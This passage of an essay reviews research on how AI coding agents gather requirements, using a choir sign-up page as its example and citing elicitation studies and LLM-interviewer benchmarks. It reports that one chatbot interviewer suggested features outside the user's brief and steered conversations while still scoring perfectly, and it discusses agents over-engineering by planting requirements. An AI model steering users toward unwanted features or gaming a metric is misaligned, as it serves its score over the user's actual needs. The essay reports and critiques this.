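The questions on the right aren't perfectly neutral. Asking someone to imagine losing the list may make the loss seem more likely than it is. But the answer describes a consequence ("I'd ask everyone again on Tuesday"), and the agent can judge whether that consequence justifies more code.

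Sometimes the agent has to offer a feature because only the user knows whether it's needed. For example, only the organiser knows whether singers would want reminders. The agent can mention the upkeep when it asks: "Reminders would need a second program that you'd have to keep running. Would your singers miss them?" The students in the robot experiment kept fewer unneeded features after seeing how long similar features had taken.

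### What makes an interview productive

Analysts can also find out what people need by having them sort cards or think aloud while they work. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments that compared elicitation methods. Interviews were among the most effective, preferably structured ones, in which the analyst works from prepared questions. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse.

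The evidence is limited. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, report that the original search found 564 candidate publications but only 30 usable studies. They added 13 more, which again favoured interviews. The studies differed too much for a standard meta-analysis, so the reviewers counted how many found an effect in each direction. Most of the studies had not been replicated. This modestly supports having an agent start from a short prepared list of questions instead of improvising.

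Knowing the customer's field also helps, but only a little. For *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2016), Aranda, Dieste and Juristo had postgraduate students interview customers about four fields that the students knew to different degrees. Knowledge of the field had a small positive effect, while the person interviewed, training and interview experience all made a big difference. Davis and colleagues, however, had concluded that experience didn't seem to matter.

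Knowledge of a field can also keep an analyst from asking. In one of Ferrari's interviews, a customer who wanted a recycling app mentioned fines. Ferrari asked about them because the remark contradicted his belief that nobody got fined for sorting rubbish wrongly, and learned that the customer's town did fine people. If the customer hadn't mentioned fines, Ferrari would probably have gone on assuming that there weren't any. A model has read about many membership systems, so when the organiser doesn't mention something, the model can easily assume whatever such systems usually contain.

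Analysts also have to decide when they have asked enough. Pitts and Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, gave 54 practising analysts a requirements task and identified the rule that each used to stop. The choice of rule affected how many requirements the analysts collected and how complete these were. In *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination* (1998), Pitts and Browne had described four possible rules. An analyst might stop when:

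- every item on a mental list has an answer
- new answers no longer change their picture of the problem
- the latest answer adds little
- they feel sure enough.

Stopping when the latest answer adds little would be a poor rule for an agent with a novice user, because one "not sure" would end the interview even if the organiser could have answered the next question. A short list of facts to collect avoids that problem and gives the agent a clear stopping point. Pitts and Browne treated more requirements as a better result, but more isn't always better for a choir, so the agent's list should contain only facts that could change what it builds.

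The 1998 study also gave analysts a second chance to ask questions. One group got the usual prompts of who, what, why, where, when and how. The other got prompts to build a scenario, ask for examples or argue the opposite case. Pitts and Browne reported that these more specific prompts made analysts less likely to stop too early, but they hadn't finished the analysis and gave no figures. "What happens if it is down for a day?" uses a scenario, and is easier to answer than "What are your reliability requirements?"

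That last question would also count as a mistake in most guides to interviewing. Bano and colleagues (2019) catalogued common interviewer mistakes, and Korn's team used five of their groups: badly worded questions, missing questions, a confusing order, weak communication and poor interaction with the customer. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) has a broader list, which includes using jargon, asking questions too technical for the person, and asking the customer for solutions. "Do you want role-based access?" is an example of all three.

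### Three questions for the choir

Suppose the organiser has typed the earlier request: "Please make a sign-up page for our singers this season. I have a free hosting account." The agent first checks the folder and the limits of the hosting plan, which it can do without help. Then it asks:

1. "Who will use the page, and roughly how many people is that?"
2. "What will they enter, and who should be able to see it?"
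3. "If the page stopped working for a day, what would happen, and who would fix it?"

| Organiser's answer | What it settles | An answer that would change the design |
|---|---|---|
| "About 40 singers, and me." | One program and one database, with no cache | "Every choir in the federation, so maybe 40,000 people." |
| "Names, emails and phone numbers. Just me." | One password for the member list, with no role system | "Parents list allergies, and each section leader sees their own children." |
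| "They'd tell me at rehearsal. I'd have to fix it, I suppose." | Emails sent directly, with no job queue or monitoring, and as little as possible to restart | "We'd lose the hall if I couldn't send the numbers on Friday." |

The agent would add a password whatever the organiser said, so the second question is meant to find out whether a password is enough. The answer about allergies would justify giving each section leader separate access, which is the role system that was excessive for the original choir. The agent also learns from the third answer that the organiser will maintain the page, which it would not have learned from any question about features.

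None of the questions asks about the plug-in layer, which the agent can leave out of a one-season page without asking.

Each question has two parts, which may already be a lot. Korn and colleagues found in early tests that their chatbot overwhelmed people by asking several things at once, so they told it to ask one question at a time, or two on the same topic. Following that advice here means sending three messages and waiting for a reply to each. If the organiser replies within a minute, the agent can ask the questions separately. Otherwise it should probably send all three together and accept that one may go unanswered.

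### Language models as interviewers

Korn's chatbot, LLMREI, conducted 33 interviews, mostly with computer science students. Fifteen participants played the owner of a hair salon and 18 played the owner of the ski resorts. Some talked to a version with a three-sentence prompt, and the others to one with detailed interview guidelines. Reviewers rated how often the chatbot made each kind of mistake, and the results were similar to those for 18 interviews conducted by students who had been taught about common mistakes. The comparison did not include professional analysts.

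The version with the short prompt did better at finding requirements. It fully uncovered 61% of those in the participants' briefs and partly uncovered another 13%. But the participants knew which facts mattered because they had just read the briefs, whereas the art historian with the paper photographs had no brief to read.

With the short prompt, about 15% of the chatbot's questions also suggested something new, compared with 10% with the long prompt. One asked the salon owner about appointment reminders, loyalty programmes and feedback collection. Korn and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions sometimes influenced the direction of the conversation. Their score counts how many of the brief's requirements the chatbot found, with no deduction for requirements it added, so a chatbot could persuade users to accept features outside the brief and still get a perfect score.

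Users can invite this themselves. When one participant couldn't describe how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, the chatbot wrote out the whole process. That may have been useful, but from then on the participant was reacting to the chatbot's design.

Individual interview questions written by language models compare well with people's. Shen and colleagues recorded interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics, then gave GPT-4o parts of the conversations and had it write the next question. Raters judged its questions no worse than the human interviewers' for relevance, clarity and how informative the answers were likely to be. When Shen and colleagues told both GPT-4o and people to avoid particular mistakes, GPT-4o's questions scored higher. But nobody answered GPT-4o's questions, so the ratings don't show what information they would have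 drawn out.

Whole interviews by newer models have gone less well. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models interview a simulated customer about 101 websites. The initial requests averaged about 22 words and left out about six requirements each, which the customer revealed only when asked a relevant question. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the missing requirements. GPT-5.2 found 13%, although it nearly always used all 20 allowed turns. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and found 8%. Telling the models to reason before each question improved the timing of their questions but didn't reliably uncover more requirements.

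The models found almost none of the requirements about visual style. They may have left colours for later, which would be sensible for a first version. The other hidden requirements were about what the site should contain and how people would interact with it. As in the coding benchmarks, questions about the number of users or the consequences of a failure would mostly have earned no credit.

The simulated customer was also instructed to reply politely that it didn't care if a question didn't concern a hidden requirement. A real organiser might say yes when asked about role-based access, but this one never would. The benchmark can therefore show that a model misses requirements, but it can't detect over-engineering that starts when a model's question creates a new requirement.

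### Whether simulated users are too easy

Simulated users make these experiments cheap, but they may make the models look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from an existing benchmark for agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and received more favourable feedback from them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that found the same predictable, well-organised replies.

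Jin and colleagues checked their simulated customer against 555 turns from 33 interviews with people. In 8% of the relevant cases it revealed information that the person hadn't, and in 13% it withheld information that the person had given. That is reasonably close, but 15 of the interviews were about a salon and 18 about a ski resort, the same topics and numbers as in Korn's study, so the "real users" were probably participants playing a part from a brief.

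On the other hand, the 32% might understate what a model would learn from a talkative organiser, because Jin's simulated customer never volunteers information, whereas real customers often do.

A test can also simulate different kinds of user, which makes it more realistic. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) based three types of user on real conversations between developers and coding agents, then tested six models on 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. Expert users gave the models what they needed in a few turns. Vague users kept talking but provided little information. The third type changed their minds, so new requirements appeared late.

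The models still wrote better requirement documents after an interview, and the programs built from those documents improved too. But the models that asked the most effective questions didn't necessarily write the best documents, so some of them apparently didn't use the answers well. Running a model in a coding harness improved its questions but not its documents.

The choir's organiser is probably closest to the vague user. More questions of the same kind are unlikely to help that user, and the agent may do better to ask for something concrete, such as last year's paper list. The list would show how many singers there were and what information the choir collected.

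### One short reply

Analysts in these studies had far more of the customer's time than an agent usually gets. Shen's interviews took place in 20-minute slots, and Korn's sessions lasted about half an hour, including the reading and the questionnaire. Professional analysts may have an hour or more. The organiser might give an agent only one short reply, such as "about 40, no big deal", and then close the laptop.

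Much of the advice on interviewing assumes that the analyst can ask follow-up questions. Ferrari learned about the traffic and the physician's real aim by following up on something odd. An agent that gets only one reply can't do this, so choosing the first question well matters more than any follow-up technique. "Who will use this, and what happens if it is down for a day?" is a good first question because it covers both the scale of use and the consequences of failure.

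A second reader could help before the agent sends its question. In *Interview Review*, Ferrari and Gnesi (2017) had reviewers examine interviews that analysts had already conducted. In 46% of the cases, the reviewers found ambiguities that the analysts had missed. The results are preliminary, but a harness could copy the idea by having another model read the organiser's request, without taking any of the organiser's time. The second model should look only for missing facts about the choir, because if it looks for missing features, it may add work, as the reviewer did in the Astropy case.

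After the reply, the agent can state its remaining assumptions, but the organiser may take them as suggestions. An organiser who reads "I'll set this up for several administrators" may decide that the choir ought to have several. If the organiser is likely to accept whatever the agent proposes, it is safer to propose the smaller build, because the agent can add a second administrator later. But the agent shouldn't leave out privacy protections to keep the build small. The organiser's "no big deal" was about the page being down for a day, so the agent shouldn't take it as permission to publish 40 phone numbers.
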